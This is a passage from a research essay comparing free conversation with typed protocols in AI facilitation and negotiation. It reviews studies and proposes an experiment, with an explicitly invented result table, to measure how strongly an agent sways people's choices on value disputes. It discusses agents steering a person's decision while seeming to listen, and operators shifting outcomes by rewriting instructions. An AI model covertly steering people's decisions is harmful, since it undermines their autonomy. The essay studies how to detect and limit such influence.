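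The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but there was little room to do so because the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. They did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers noticed that the AI often restated an unusual proposal, which may have made it seem more reasonable. They hadn't planned this analysis, so the exact figures need another test.

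Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet turns were no more evenly spread among the three people. A patient might likewise feel that an agent had listened to her while it steered her decision, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't show who had prevailed.

AI facilitators have done better on problems with a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups reached the correct decision with each of two kinds of AI facilitation, compared with 15 of 46 without any. In an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), participants were given different pieces of information, and groups with an AI facilitator shared about three more facts on average than groups without one. Human facilitators made no significant difference. An AI facilitator might therefore well help with an inquiry,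 such as when the patient, her nurse and her daughter try to work out whether the dispenser was faulty. But the experiments are not evidence that it would be as successful in helping them rank health and privacy.

### Bargaining with and without words

Negotiation is the only type of dialogue in which researchers have directly compared free conversation with a narrow set of permitted moves. They usually compare agents that can write whatever they like with agents that can only exchange numerical offers.

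In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models, in which the buyer knew the likely demand for a product and the seller didn't. Removing ordinary language raised the buyer's average share of the gains from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini, but the same change shifted the split towards the seller for two of Google's Gemini models.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found much smaller differences in a negotiation over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. These are the median prices:

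| Negotiators | Free text | Numerical offers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled at the seller's minimum whether or not they could use words, so taking words away could hardly make the seller worse off. People split the difference either way. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because these were small models negotiating with copies of themselves, while Liang and Xu tested newer models on a more complicated problem.

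Prices are also easier than privacy to negotiate without words. The patient could counter with two weeks of reminders without explaining herself, but she couldn't use a number to say that she minds about her daughter and not about her nurse.

The choice of model can matter even when everyone has the same freedom to talk. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees, with no preset protocol and no human approval during the bargaining. The company ran four copies of the market, and the one that counted produced 186 deals. In two of the other copies, each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

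For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer, large differences given the median price of $12. But people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was even. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If the patient had her own agent to negotiate with the clinic's, and hers was weaker, she might do worse without noticing.

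An agent's negotiating style also affects the outcome. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all based on GPT-4o mini. In about 120,000 negotiations, agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often but claimed less of each deal, and more dominant agents claimed more. Since every agent used the same model, an operator could shift the results just by rewriting the agent's instructions, without changing the protocol.

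### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have randomly assigned people to either a typed protocol or a free conversation for a value dispute with an AI. De Wynter and Yuan compared debates with and without dialogue rules, but they used a different model in each, so the rules may not explain the difference.

Two other randomised studies offer useful methods, but neither compares a typed protocol with free conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments that assigned people to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how immoral various acts were, talked to a chatbot for five minutes at a time, and were asked to complete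 another set of ratings two weeks later.

A suitable experiment would need a decision that participants care about but can't do them much harm. For example, people could use an app for a daily task and decide whether it should tell a friend when they miss a day. The researchers would randomly choose whether the agent argued for or against telling the friend, and whether the conversation was free or followed a typed protocol. The model, facts and time limit would be the same in every group. The participant would always make the final choice, because otherwise a difference between groups could come from the ending rule.

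The agent's influence is then the gap between what people choose when it argues for telling the friend and what they choose when it argues against. Here is an invented result:

| Type of conversation | Agent argues for telling | Agent argues against telling | Agent's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 60% choose to tell | 40% choose to tell | 20 points |
| Typed protocol | 55% choose to tell | 45% choose to tell | 10 points |

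In this example, the protocol halves the agent's influence. Having the agent argue both sides also avoids the problem with the *Model vs. User* results, because a model's general leaning towards privacy would affect both columns.

A third type of conversation, in which people label each message as a claim, a question or a concession but the program allows any reply, would help explain such a result. If this reduced the agent's influence as much as the full protocol did, the benefit would come from slowing down and thinking about one's words, and the rules on legal replies would be unnecessary. The researchers should also vary who speaks first and use several models, since Sachdeva and van Nuenen's results depended heavily on both.

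Less influence isn't always better, because the agent may have a good point. Two further measurements would help. First, the researchers could have the agent make a deliberate factual mistake, such as counting a completed day as missed, and compare how often people corrected it. Second, two weeks later, they could show everyone the best arguments on both sides and ask whether they would still make the same choice. The protocol would look better if fewer people regretted their decision. The researchers should also keep the messages, since *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people and models can get similar overall results by behaving quite differently.

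Researchers testing whether the rules change who prevails would have to include everyone they had assigned in their analysis, even those who gave up halfway. A typed protocol may annoy people, and if the impatient ones left, the remaining group might be harder to persuade for reasons unrelated to the rules.

The experiment would need 784 people in each of the four groups in the table, or 3,136 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in influence at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a difference that reliably requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors, and with n people per group and choices close to evenly split, the standard error is about 1/√n. Adding the label-only conversation would bring the total to 4,704, which is still fewer than took part in the tests of the Habermas Machine.
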